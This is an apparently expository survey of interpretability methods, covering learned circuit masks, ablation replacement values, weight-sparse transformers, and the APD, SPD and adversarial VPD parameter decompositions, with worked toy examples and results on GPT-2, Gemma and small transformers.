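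Caples and colleagues attribute the gap to integrated gradients scoring latents one at a time. Suppose three early latents each add 1 to the input of a later latent, which writes the total of 3 to the answer. The later latent scores 3 and the early ones score 1 each, so a threshold of 2 keeps only the later latent, which then receives no input and writes 0. A mask trained on squared error plus a penalty of 0.5 per latent would avoid this, because keeping only the later latent gives a loss of 9 + 0.5 = 9.5, while keeping all four gives 0 + 2 = 2. Caples and colleagues have not confirmed that this happens in Gemma.

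The faithfulness comparison also favours the mask, because the mask is trained to optimise nearly the same quantity. On completeness, which neither method optimises, both scored close to the ideal of 0, and integrated gradients was sometimes slightly closer.

They also checked a 55-latent circuit for subject-verb agreement. They picked five random subsets of 14 latents, set the latents in each subset to their average values in both the circuit and the full model, and compared the logit differences. Many of the pairs of logit differences nearly matched, and removing all 55 latents from the full model brought the logit difference to 0, which is chance. But this check only removes parts of the circuit. In the earlier three-part sum, a circuit consisting of C would pass perfectly, because the check never changes A and B separately.

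Across ten masks with different sparsity penalties, the latents in the smaller circuits nearly always reappeared in the larger ones. The selection is therefore stable when the penalty changes, though it could still consistently favour one of two redundant latents. Another reader compared the method to lasso regression, which tends to keep one of a group of interacting variables and drop the rest.

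The most convincing evidence comes from a test on the intact model, without ablation. The dictionary circuit relies heavily on latents that detect repeated tokens. If the name in the lookup has appeared before, the model gives a value, and otherwise it predicts an error. But these latents respond to any repetition, whether or not the earlier name was a key. Caples and colleagues therefore wrote a dictionary with the ages as keys and the names as values and looked up "Ethan", which would raise an error in Python. Gemma gave the digit 1 a probability of 66 per cent and "Traceback" 8 per cent. The circuit analysis had correctly predicted the full model's mistake, although the post shows this for only one pair of prompts.

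### Masks over weights, heads and edges

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes one line of work behind these masks. In 2018, Louizos and colleagues pruned networks by drawing each mask at random from a distribution with trainable parameters, which helps keep masks from getting stuck at intermediate values. Cao and colleagues used this method in 2021 to find circuits among a model's weights, and Conmy and colleagues used it in 2023 to find circuits among nodes such as attention heads. Li and Janson applied the masks to edges, the connections between nodes. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, also treats circuit search as an optimisation over edges.

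Savarese and colleagues rejected random masks because they make the output change from one pass to the next, and the fixed mask at the end may behave differently from the random ones used in training. Li and Janson kept the randomness and gave each edge a probability θ of belonging to the circuit. With probability θ(1 − θ), training draws the edge's mask uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets it to exactly 0 or 1. At θ = 0.5, the mask is fractional a quarter of the time and 0 or 1 three-eighths of the time each. This resembles the stochastic masking described earlier, but the randomness disappears as θ approaches 0 or 1 during the search. Once an edge's θ reaches 0, the edge is always fully removed, so the search no longer tests the effect of turning it partly on.

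OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* applied learned masks to models trained to be easy to interpret. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. Each node has a trainable number between −1 and 1, which a step function converts directly into a mask of 0 or 1. The backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid in place of the slope of the step, which is the kind of approximate gradient Savarese and colleagues wanted to avoid. The loss combines the task error with the number of nodes kept, and one mask applies to all of a task's prompts and tokens.

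At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models of similar ability. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer detect an opening quote and its type, and an attention head in a later layer copies the type to the end of the string. Learned masks also found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradients, at every loss the researchers tried. Because these nodes were part of the model itself, this result bears on whether the advantage of learned masks depends on autoencoder latents, a question readers raised about the Gemma work.

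With enough nodes to choose from, however, a search can evidently assemble a small working circuit that the model doesn't use. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a February 2026 post by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicated the main results but found that the same pruning method reached a low loss even on a nonsense task. It also reports that some nodes play different roles in the pruned model than in the original, that the pruned model can lack attention patterns important to the original, and that the circuits may not generalise as the original does.

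### What replaces a removed part

All these methods replace a removed activation with another value, and the choice of value affects which parts appear important. The usual choices are zero, the average activation, or the activation from a random prompt (resampling). Li and Janson add a fourth, a constant that they optimise to make the ablated model's output as close as possible to the original's.

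Ablating part of a model can do two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information the part carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, when it gives later layers false information or a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. Two small cases show the difference. In one, the part is −1 on half of the prompts and +1 on the other half, and later layers use only its square, so the output is always 1. In the other, the part is 2 or 4 equally often, and the output equals that value. The table gives the mean squared error after ablation.

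| Replacement | Values −1 and +1, output is the square | Values 2 and 4, output is the value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled | 0 | 2 |
| Optimised constant | 0 | 1 |

In the squared case, the part gives later layers no information that affects the output, yet zero and average ablation both make it look important. In the other case, the part does carry information, and even the best constant leaves an error of 1. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do better than the optimised constant, so they attribute any error above that constant's to spoofing.

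The excess was large in practice. They ablated each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For the median part, the damage under the optimised constant was 33.0 per cent of the damage under averages, 17.7 per cent of that under resampling and 11.1 per cent of that under zeros. By this measure, about two-thirds of the importance that average ablation assigned to a typical part came from the replacement. The ranking of parts also changed. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, which inserts the part's value from a matched prompt with different names, was 0.907 for the optimised constant, 0.825 for averages and 0.590 for zeros.

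An optimised constant doesn't repair a circuit that is missing parts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) checked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Fitting constants jointly for each circuit improved agreement for some circuits on a Python docstring task but left large gaps on indirect object identification. Adding 63 rules that restored particular heads at particular positions raised agreement on the model's errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, which suggests the original circuit left out heads the model uses.

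The choice of data to average over also matters. Caples and colleagues averaged within each task, so removing a latent that is equally active on every prompt, by setting it to its average, changes nothing. They did this to keep latents for "this is Python code" out of the circuits. The resulting circuit explains why the model answers one prompt differently from another, but omits whatever the model needs for all of them. A reader also found that the code released with the post computed running averages incorrectly, which made them too noisy. The effect on the results is unknown.

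The OpenAI team instead used averages over the whole training distribution. They had also tried inserting values from a paired prompt, which made good scores much easier to get but missed parts of the circuits. In one task, for example, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the swap doesn't change the name and the heads that copy it appear irrelevant. Their circuits performed much worse when the nodes outside them were replaced with random values from the training distribution rather than averages.

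### Masks on the connections between latents

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a preliminary study, applies a learned mask of 0 or 1 to every fixed weight between two latents in different layers. The masks stay the same on all inputs. They are meant to make each latent depend on only a few earlier ones, so that a researcher can read its inputs directly.

The network combines cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs with sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs, and each training step runs it in two modes. In the ordinary mode, the latents read the target model's activations. In the sparse mode, each latent reads only the target model's initial vectors and the outputs of earlier latents to which it has an open connection. The loss penalizes reconstruction error in both modes and the number of open connections, and another term is meant to keep the sparse connections faithful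 to the target model. Without the ordinary mode, the network could learn to produce the right activations through a different mechanism from the target model's.

The only test so far used Pythia-70m, a six-layer model, with 4,096 latents in each dictionary. Reconstruction improved with more connections, but it was poor even with all of them open, because each layer's errors feed into the next. Many latents died, as they did in ordinary dictionaries trained for comparison. Many connections made sense. For example, a latent for capitalised words after "of" drew mainly on latents for "of", but it had 169 inputs, most of them for "of" in different contexts. This is feature splitting, where one broad latent breaks into many narrow ones, and the masks couldn't merge them. The post's author expects a clear gain in interpretability only below about 20 connections per latent, and doubts that the results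 give much more insight than the largest weights of ordinary dictionaries.

The total size of the masks is another obstacle. A single mask between two of these dictionaries has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or nearly 17 million, and the number of dictionary pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

### One fixed list of numbers

These masks, whether over latents, nodes or connections, are lists of numbers that training adjusts directly, and no network predicts them from the input. Each new task therefore needs a new mask, and finding a good one can take many attempts. The OpenAI team tuned the settings by running 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task.

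A fixed list also can't vary with the prompt. If half the prompts in a task need latent P and the other half need latent Q, the mask keeps both, so the circuit for each prompt includes a latent it didn't need. In the dictionary task, one circuit covers both successful and failed lookups. The circuit's size therefore describes the whole task and is a poor guide to how many latents a single prediction required.

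The method also uses the learned mask values to ablate the latents. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this direct masking too weak a test, and circuits found this way can fail when an adversary chooses the masks.

Caples and colleagues note that a fixed list of latents is limiting for text that follows no template. Without fixed positions, they would need a single mask for all tokens and could no longer compute an average for each position. They suggest learning a separate mask for each token role, together with a classifier that assigns the roles, so that the mask would depend on the input.

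## Stochastic Parameter Decomposition: a network that predicts which weights can be removed

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) replaces the fixed mask with one that small networks predict for each input. It builds on an earlier method for splitting up a network's weights that took too much compute and was too fragile to use beyond toy networks.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

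Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treated all of a network's weights as one long vector and wrote it as a sum of vectors of the same length, which they call parameter components. For example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue may be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but together they form one vector. Removing that vector should change the output on a prompt about the colour of the sky but not on other prompts.

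Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), trains the components towards three goals. The components should add up to the network's weights, which Braun and colleagues call faithfulness. This is stricter than a circuit's faithfulness score, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. The network should need as few components as possible on any one input. Each component should be simple, spanning few layers and having matrices of low rank.

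Each training step first estimates how much the output would change without each component, by multiplying the gradient of the output with respect to each weight by the component's value for that weight and summing the products. APD then applies BatchTopK to these scores and runs the network on the sum of the components it keeps. Training adjusts the components until this reduced network reproduces the target model's output. On the toy network that holds five features in two dimensions, APD recovered one component per feature. Their directions were almost exactly right (cosine similarity 0.998), but they were only 89 per cent as long as the true components.

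Two of the main weaknesses that Braun and colleagues acknowledged in APD are its memory use and its dependence on k. Each component can be as large as the whole network. One of their toy networks has 100,000 weights in its MLP, so 130 full-rank components for it contain 13 million numbers. Researchers also have to set k in advance, although they would not normally know how many components a real network needs. If k is too high, some batches have more active components than features, and training spreads one computation over several components.

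The third weakness is that the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas removing a component is a large one. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens with scores of 8 and 0, giving the first an attention weight of 0.9997, and one component supplies the score of 8. Removing that component would lower the weight to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a drop of only about 0.003, because small changes to such a high score have almost no effect on the weight.

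### Subcomponents, gates and random masks

SPD uses much smaller parts. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W as a sum of C rank-one matrices, the subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

A subcomponent takes the dot product of the incoming vector with V_c and outputs U_c scaled by the result. For the toy network with 100,000 MLP weights, 100 subcomponents for each of its two matrices have 210,000 parameters in total. The number of subcomponents, C, can exceed the rank of the matrix, so SPD can separate features in superposition. However, SPD splits a mechanism that has rank above one or spans several layers into multiple subcomponents, which researchers have to group afterwards.

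For each subcomponent, SPD trains a separate causal importance function, a very small MLP with 16 hidden neurons in most of the experiments. Its only input is the inner activation

h_c = V_c · a

where a is the vector that W receives in the target model. This corresponds to a transcoder latent's pre-activation, but the MLP replaces the threshold with a curve that training can shape. A hard sigmoid, which leaves values between 0 and 1 alone and cuts off the rest, turns the MLP's output into the causal importance g_c. On the five-feature network the curves came out much like thresholds. *Making sense of parameter-space decomposition* (2025), an explanatory post on the method, points out that they tend to switch on at higher values for the second matrix, where the features overlap.

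SPD then applies stochastic masking, with a separate random draw r_c for each subcomponent:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

The masked matrix is Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ. Training runs the model with all its matrices masked in this way and measures how far its output is from the target model's. The full loss is

L = L_faith + β₁ L_stoch + β₂ L_layer + β₃ Σ |g_c|^p

L_faith is the average squared difference between W and the sum of its subcomponents. L_stoch is the reconstruction loss under random masks. L_layer is the same loss with only one matrix masked at a time, which makes the training signal less noisy. The last term penalises the importances over all subcomponents. One random draw of the masks per training step was enough.

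Without the last term, the causal importance functions could output 1 for every subcomponent. Every mask would then be 1 whatever the random draw, and the masked model would be the sum of all the subcomponents, which L_faith already keeps close to the target model. The reconstruction loss would be close to zero, but the importances wouldn't show which subcomponents can be removed.

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see with a single subcomponent that adds an amount a to the output. Its mask is uniform between g and 1, so the average squared error is a²(1 − g)²/3. With p = 1 and a penalty of βg, the total loss is lowest at

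g = 1 − 3β / (2a²)

or at 0 if this is negative. With β = 0.003, a subcomponent that adds 1 gets an importance of 0.9955, and one that adds 0.05 gets 0. If β rises to 0.3, the first subcomponent's importance drops to 0.55, although the output needs it just as much as before.

SPD penalises the importances rather than the sizes of the weights, so it avoids the shrinkage seen in APD. The penalty also discourages needless splitting. If SPD splits a subcomponent in two, both halves are still needed to produce the output, so both keep an importance near 1 and the penalty doubles. By contrast, in a sparse autoencoder with a squared penalty, replacing a latent that has activation 1 with two identical latents at 0.5 reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.5.

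Random masks also help training. In APD, a component outside the top k receives no gradient, so training can't correct it on that input. In SPD, even a subcomponent with an importance of 0 is usually partly on, so it can still receive a gradient.

### Toy networks with known mechanisms

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on networks small enough that they knew, or believed they knew, the right decomposition. The first type of network compresses sparse features into fewer dimensions and then recovers them. When a feature is present, only its column of the first weight matrix matters, so the right decomposition has one subcomponent per column. On a network with five features, SPD started with 20 subcomponents. Training shrank 15 to almost nothing, and the other five matched the columns.

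The second type has an extra identity matrix in the middle, which returns its input unchanged. It tests whether SPD suffers from feature splitting. A transcoder trained on a plain linear map can always reduce its loss by adding latents that each cover a smaller range of inputs. SPD should gain nothing from extra pieces, because all of them have to add up to the original matrix. SPD found two subcomponents for the 2 × 2 identity matrix, both important on nearly every input. The particular pair matters little, since many pairs add up to the same matrix, but a researcher can recover the whole matrix by grouping subcomponents that are always important together.

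The third type computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. One neuron per function would cover only half of them, so the trained network spreads each function over many neurons. SPD split the matrix feeding the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function. Each subcomponent used the same neurons for its function as the target network, with nearly the same strengths. The last type computes the same functions with the neurons divided between two or three layers.

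| Toy network | SPD | APD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 subcomponents, 99% of true length | 5 components, 89% of true length |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 subcomponents, 101% of true length | 40 components, 94% of true length |
| The same two networks with an identity matrix | every feature, plus 2 or 10 subcomponents for the identity | failed |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, one layer | 100 input subcomponents and one output group of rank 50 | 100 components covering both matrices |
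| 100 functions, 50 neurons, two layers | the same, with the output group spread over both layers | similar to one layer, with more errors |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons, three layers | 102 input groups and one output group of rank 51 | failed |

The results for the matrices that write the neurons' outputs are weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers did not know the answer beforehand. They thought the output matrix might contain one mechanism per function, as Braun and colleagues had claimed, or might act as a single block. SPD produced 50 subcomponents, many of them important whatever the input. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the matrix was a single block and that APD had split it wrongly because of a badly chosen k. In a discussion of the paper, they explained that SPD usually splits a matrix when a nonlinearity comes directly after it and keeps it whole when the network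 uses it as one linear map. This fits the toy network, where a ReLU follows the input matrix and none follows the output matrix. The explanation supports their conclusion, but the experiment did not test that conclusion against an independently known answer.

In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions were slightly larger than the target's, and the researchers could not explain why. The results for the deeper networks also varied with the random seed. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a summary by Goodfire, where the researchers now work, says that SPD still shows "non-trivial sensitivity" to its settings and that they had tested it only on models where they knew what to look for.

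### A false split caused by negative masks

Raising the importance penalty on the 50-neuron network produced a misleading result. SPD broke the output matrix into about 100 pieces, roughly one per function, instead of 50 that act together. The importances of the matching pieces fell far below 1, and the reconstruction losses rose. This resembled feature splitting, which parameter decomposition was supposed to avoid, but it was caused by a larger penalty, with the number of available subcomponents unchanged.

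In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues traced the split to an error in the hard sigmoid. This function is flat below 0, so a causal importance function whose output fell there would receive no gradient and could get stuck. To prevent this, they had given the hard sigmoid a slight slope below 0 when computing masks. An output of −20 then became an importance of −0.2, and the mask could fall anywhere between −0.2 and 1. They had reasoned that if a subcomponent doesn't affect the output, multiplying it by a slightly negative number shouldn't either. But the penalty treated every negative importance as 0, so it didn't discourage negative values.

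This probably did damage by giving the causal importance function extra freedom. A mask drawn between −0.2 and 1 averages 0.4, compared with 0.5 for one drawn between 0 and 1. By making the importance more or less negative, the function could adjust how much of a supposedly irrelevant subcomponent was present on average, and so could itself contribute to the output.

The researchers could tell this split was suspicious because they knew the network. For models they don't understand, they suggest checking that the masked model performs almost as well as the original and that most inputs have some subcomponents with an importance of 1. Another option is to insert an identity matrix into a language model and see whether SPD recovers it as one block.

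### An induction circuit

The original causal importance functions take one activation at a time, which limits them in a transformer. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". The second "bank" is probably more important for what follows, but if both have the same activation, the function must assign them the same importance. Christensen and Smith therefore put a small single-head attention network before the causal importance functions. It gathers information from the other tokens and encodes positions, and each subcomponent's own MLP then computes its importance from the result. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, training ran at six steps per second, compared with nine for the original functions.

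They tested this on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Each input had 64 tokens, with a special token s at a random position and again at the end. The task was to predict the token m that followed the first s. In the first layer, m attends to the s before it, so m carries the information that it came after s. In the second layer, the final s attends to m and copies it. A head that does this is called an induction head.

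An attention head compares tokens by applying a query matrix to the token that attends and a key matrix to the tokens it attends to. A value matrix determines what the head copies. The table gives the average number of important subcomponents at each position.

| Matrix | First s | m | Final s | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Layer 1 key | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.183 |
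| Layer 1 value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 query | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2 key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 value | 0 | 5.053 | 0 | 0 |

The result is almost exactly the expected circuit. Five of the six matrices used only one of 100 available subcomponents across all inputs. The second layer's value matrix used 11, which Christensen and Smith attribute to the need to distinguish 128 possible tokens. They also worked out how m attends to the s before it. The first layer's key matrix converts a token's position into something that matches the next position. When they removed the position information from m's query, its attention to the first s fell from 1.0 to 0.094.

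The masked model's output was very close to the target's, partly because Christensen and Smith also trained with direct masking. As an independent comparison, the KL divergence from the target's attention patterns was only 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. Some of this divergence may come from tokens that don't affect the answer, since the loss covered only the final prediction. Still, the decomposition matches the network's answer better than it matches everything the first layer does.

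### Basketball and golf in GPT-2

Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They used the simpler functions without attention between tokens, though each function took the whole incoming vector as input.

Because the training data is only two sentences, most of the model is irrelevant to it, and the optimiser can build a new, shorter mechanism in subcomponents that the data leaves unused. Christensen and Smith often saw it keep extra subcomponents active in the last layer so that the other layers could be almost empty. A few subcomponents that write "golf" or "basketball" directly into the final layer would reproduce both sentences without revealing anything about GPT-2.

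The remedy was a partial reconstruction loss. Each training step replaces a random subset of layers with masked versions and leaves the rest of GPT-2 intact. This makes a shortcut in the last layer unreliable, because that layer may not be replaced, and the shortcut may also clash with the original layers around it. The partial losses had a hundred times the weight of the ordinary ones.

The final decomposition had 96 active subcomponents, a reported 99 per cent reduction on the whole model. This count slightly overstates the reduction, because a head with no active query or key subcomponents still spreads its attention evenly over the tokens. In the first-layer MLP, two subcomponents were active only for Bryant, on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one was active only for Woods, on "Woods".

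To test them, Christensen and Smith edited the original GPT-2. For a subcomponent with read direction v and write direction u, both scaled to length 1, they changed the weight matrix to

W − (uᵀ W v) u vᵀ

which removes everything W does along that pair of directions. The probability of the right sport fell sharply, while the other athlete's sentence was largely unaffected. They also checked the edits against 100 generated sentences about unrelated facts. For Bryant, the effect was largest when they removed both subcomponents. They suggest that "Kobe" alone already points to basketball, whereas "Tiger" is not usually a name.

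These edits are good evidence that the directions matter in GPT-2 itself, since they don't depend on the masked model. But they don't show that the directions store the athlete's sport. A subcomponent that activates on "Woods" in the first layer might help the model recognise the name, and removing it would then impair GPT-2's recall of every fact about Woods. Christensen and Smith found that the edited model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, and took this to mean that the edit removed only the link from athlete to sport. But that prompt doesn't contain the name, so the subcomponent would barely activate, whether it stores the sport or helps recognise the name. Testing other facts about Woods, such as his nationality, would be more informative.

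The location of these facts is also uncertain. Causal tracing, an older method that restores parts of a corrupted run, suggests that editing them could work in any of the first six MLP layers. Christensen and Smith removed the layer where editing works best and the model still gave the right answer, so the fact cannot be stored only there. They could not test the first layer this way, because removing it destroys the model's predictions.

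### Could the causal importance function do the computing?

A causal importance function is a neural network, so it might solve part of the problem that the subcomponents are supposed to explain. This is a reason to keep the gate simple in transcoders and sparse autoencoders. If detecting a feature takes a complicated function, the feature may exist in that function rather than in the target model.

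*Making sense of parameter-space decomposition* considers the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The correct decomposition has two subcomponents, one for each coordinate. But a decomposition could also arrange several subcomponents in a ring and let the causal importance function switch on whichever one points in the same direction as the input. Suppose there are four, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, each returning the part of the input along its own direction, and the inputs are unit vectors in those directions. Then a single subcomponent gives the right output for every input. The four add up to twice the identity matrix, so adding two filler subcomponents that sum to minus the identity satisfies L_faith, and the fillers have an importance of 0 on every input.

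The correct pair needs one subcomponent for inputs at 0 and 90 degrees and two for the others, an average of 1.5, while the ring always needs one. Under direct masking both have zero error, so the ring has the lower loss. Under random masks, the fillers and the other members of the ring are partly on, and the ring's average squared error is 1/6. With a penalty of β per important subcomponent, the ring's loss is β + 1/6 and the correct pair's is 1.5β, so the ring is better only if β is above 1/3.

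Bushnaq and colleagues reply that because the masks are random, the model can't rely on the causal importance function to switch off exactly the right parts, so the function can't help compute the output. They conclude that SPD should be compatible with any way of predicting importances, however complex. They expect even the smallest positive penalty to make the right decomposition the best one in an idealised setting where inactive mechanisms have no effect on the output and training has no noise.

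Their reply has worked for the networks where researchers could check it, apart from the error with negative masks, which let the function affect the computation again. It is also a reason to want a more expressive function. Suppose a query subcomponent is strongly active, but none of the earlier tokens has a matching key. The subcomponent could be removed safely, but a function that takes only its activation has no information about the keys and will probably mark it as important. Bushnaq and colleagues raise the same concern about information from later layers. Random masks don't correct this kind of mistake, because a subcomponent with an importance of 1 is always fully on, so only the penalty discourages it.

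But this reply covers only what the causal importance function might compute. In Christensen and Smith's work on GPT-2, the shortcuts were in the subcomponents themselves, and random masks did not prevent them when the data consisted of two sentences. Training on more text makes such shortcuts harder to learn, since each one would produce errors on the other text. The masks still test only inputs in the training data, though, so an importance of 0 on unfamiliar text is an untested prediction.

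Random masks can also miss a cancelling pair when the penalty is high, as in the earlier sum with A and B, and many small pairs are even easier to miss. Suppose there are 100 pairs, all with an importance of 0, and in each pair one subcomponent adds 0.01 to the output and the other subtracts 0.01. Random masks produce an average squared error of 100 × 0.01² / 6, or about 0.0017, which a modest penalty easily outweighs. But keeping every positive subcomponent and removing every negative one changes the output by 1, a squared error of 1. So a mechanism spread over many small parts can look irrelevant under random masks even though the output depends on it. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues reported that choosing masks adversarially was important for identifying the parts a language model needs, and said this casts doubt on methods that ablate at random without an adversary, as SPD does.

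## Adversarial Parameter Decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model

adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) adds to SPD an optimiser that searches, during training, for the damaging combinations of masks that random draws miss. Bushnaq and colleagues developed it in 2026, after running SPD on language models had exposed problems that they had missed on toy networks. They applied it to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of their 67-million-parameter transformer, which they had trained themselves on an uncopyrighted part of the Pile, a large public dataset of text.

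VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and its mask formula, m = g + (1 − g) r, where g is the causal importance and r can take any value from 0 to 1. The training loss has five terms.

| Term | What it penalises | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the target's output under masks chosen to damage it | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | the same divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
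| Importance minimality | causal importances above 0 | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | heavy use of any one subcomponent | 0.0001 |
| Delta penalty | the squared difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

The coefficients differ so much because the terms are on different scales. At the end of training, the delta penalty made up 24.0 of a total loss of 24.6. Bushnaq and colleagues found that its coefficient matters little and advise setting it too high rather than too low. The competing terms were much smaller. The published values imply that adversarial masks contributed about 0.29, random masks 0.12 and the two sparsity penalties together 0.22.

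### Finding damaging masks by gradient ascent

The adversary is an optimiser that uses projected gradient ascent. It runs the masked model, calculates how the reconstruction loss would change with each r, and moves every r in the direction that raises the loss. It then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

In the earlier three-part sum, A and B cancel and only C has an importance of 1, so the squared error is 9(r_A − r_B)². If r starts at 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, the error is only 0.09. One step with a step size of 0.1 moves the values to 0.78 and 0.32, and the error rises to 1.9. The next step would take them to 1.61 and −0.51, so the optimiser clips them to 1 and 0, where the error reaches its maximum of 9.

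Training then adjusts the subcomponents and the causal importance function to lower the same loss. For this sum, the easiest way is to raise the importances of A and B to 1, so that the adversary can no longer change either mask. The adversary's search takes many more steps in a real network, so a reported adversarial loss means little unless the number of steps is also given.

Bushnaq and colleagues kept the random masks because training with adversarial masks alone tends to stall early. The random masks also prevent training from improving the worst case at the expense of the average case.

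For both losses, training draws a number from 1 to 24 for each token and masks that many matrices, leaving the rest intact. This covers both of SPD's reconstruction losses in a single forward pass, whereas masking one matrix at a time would need 24 forward passes per step.

### Leftover weights

SPD's subcomponents only approximately add up to the weight matrix W. VPD treats the remainder as an additional part, the delta component:

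Δ = W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ

The parts now add up to W exactly. The method fixes the importance of Δ at 0 on every input, so the mask on Δ can always take any value, and the adversary chooses that mask too. If the model's output depended on a computation in Δ, changing the mask would damage the output, so training would tend to move that computation into the subcomponents.

In practice the reconstruction losses never reach zero, so this protection is incomplete. Δ can also have any rank, so it could hold a far more complicated computation than a subcomponent can. The delta penalty therefore keeps Δ small as well. After training, the subcomponents without Δ had a validation loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the target model, so very little was left in Δ.

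### Two circuits in one subcomponent

A rank-one subcomponent can still combine more than one circuit. Suppose one circuit reads direction a and writes direction u, and another reads direction b and also writes u. Their sum, u aᵀ + u bᵀ = u (a + b)ᵀ, is also rank one. If the model needs the first circuit on 300 tokens and the second on 700 others, a merged subcomponent is important on 1,000 tokens. Two separate subcomponents are also important on 1,000 tokens in total, so the importance penalty does not favour separating them.

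Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a few subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activations pointed along the read direction and the other when they pointed against it. They also cite a theoretical construction that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide. The circuits form groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons, so eight subcomponents could replace all 64 without increasing the importance penalty.

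The frequency penalty makes merging more expensive. For one subcomponent, let s be the sum of g^p over all N tokens in a training batch. When the importances are close to 0 or 1, s is roughly the number of tokens on which the subcomponent is important. The two penalties, each added up over all subcomponents, are

importance: s / N

frequency: s log₂(1 + s) / N

The merged subcomponent in the example has s log₂(1 + s) = 9,967. If each circuit were needed on 500 tokens, the two separate subcomponents would total 8,969, about 10 per cent less. With 300 and 700 tokens, the total would be 9,087.

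An importance of 0 also means different things for common and rare mechanisms, because the penalty per use rises with frequency. With the published coefficients and a training batch of 32,768 tokens (64 sequences of 512), the penalty is 0.0003 per use for a subcomponent that is important on one token in the batch and 0.0017 per use for one that is important on every token. A mechanism in constant use must therefore improve the reconstruction more than five times as much per token as a very rare one to outweigh its penalty.

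The argument for the logarithm concerns how precisely a subcomponent's numbers have to be stored. Rounding them causes a small error on every token where the model uses the subcomponent. If the model uses it twice as often, the total error doubles. Keeping the total constant then takes one extra bit per number if the error is proportional to the rounding, or half a bit if it grows with the square of the rounding. Frequently used subcomponents therefore have longer descriptions. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident that it is the best choice.

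The frequency penalty favors any split into less frequent pieces, including false splits, such as dividing one mechanism into copies for different contexts. Only the reconstruction losses prevent false splits, so the penalty is safe only if the masks are harsh enough.

### Annealing the exponent

Both penalties raise the importances to a power p. Ideally they would count the subcomponents with an importance above 0, which requires a p close to 0, but training is much easier with a larger p. So p starts at 2.0 and falls steadily to 0.4 over 400,000 steps, passing 1 after 250,000.

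Lowering p during training changes which importances the penalty pushes down hardest. An importance of 0.1 contributes 0.01 when p is 2 and 0.40 when p is 0.4, while an importance of 0.9 contributes 0.81 and 0.96. The penalty's slope matters more for training than its value. At p = 2, the slope is steepest for large importances. By the end of training, it is steep near 0 and much flatter near 1, so the penalty pushes small importances down to 0 and mostly leaves large ones alone. As a result, the number of active subcomponents starts high and falls throughout the run.

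### A causal importance function larger than its target

VPD uses one transformer to predict all the importances, whereas SPD gave each subcomponent its own very small network. At each token, VPD collects the 24 activation vectors that enter the target's weight matrices, rescales them and joins them into a list of 27,648 numbers. A linear map reduces the list to 2,048 numbers, which pass through eight transformer layers with 16 attention heads each. Another linear map then produces 38,912 outputs, one for each subcomponent, and a hard sigmoid limits them to between 0 and 1.

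The published sizes imply that this network has about 540 million parameters, with 57 million in the input map, 403 million in the eight layers and 80 million in the output map. That is about eight times as many parameters as the target model has, and 19 times the 28 million weights that VPD decomposes. The subcomponents' read and write vectors add another 121 million parameters.

Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the hard sigmoid, whose slope below 0 had allowed negative masks in SPD. It now outputs exactly 0 for any negative input. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the network, uses a small artificial slope there, but only when the adjustment would raise the value. This lets a switched-off subcomponent come back without letting its value drift further below 0.

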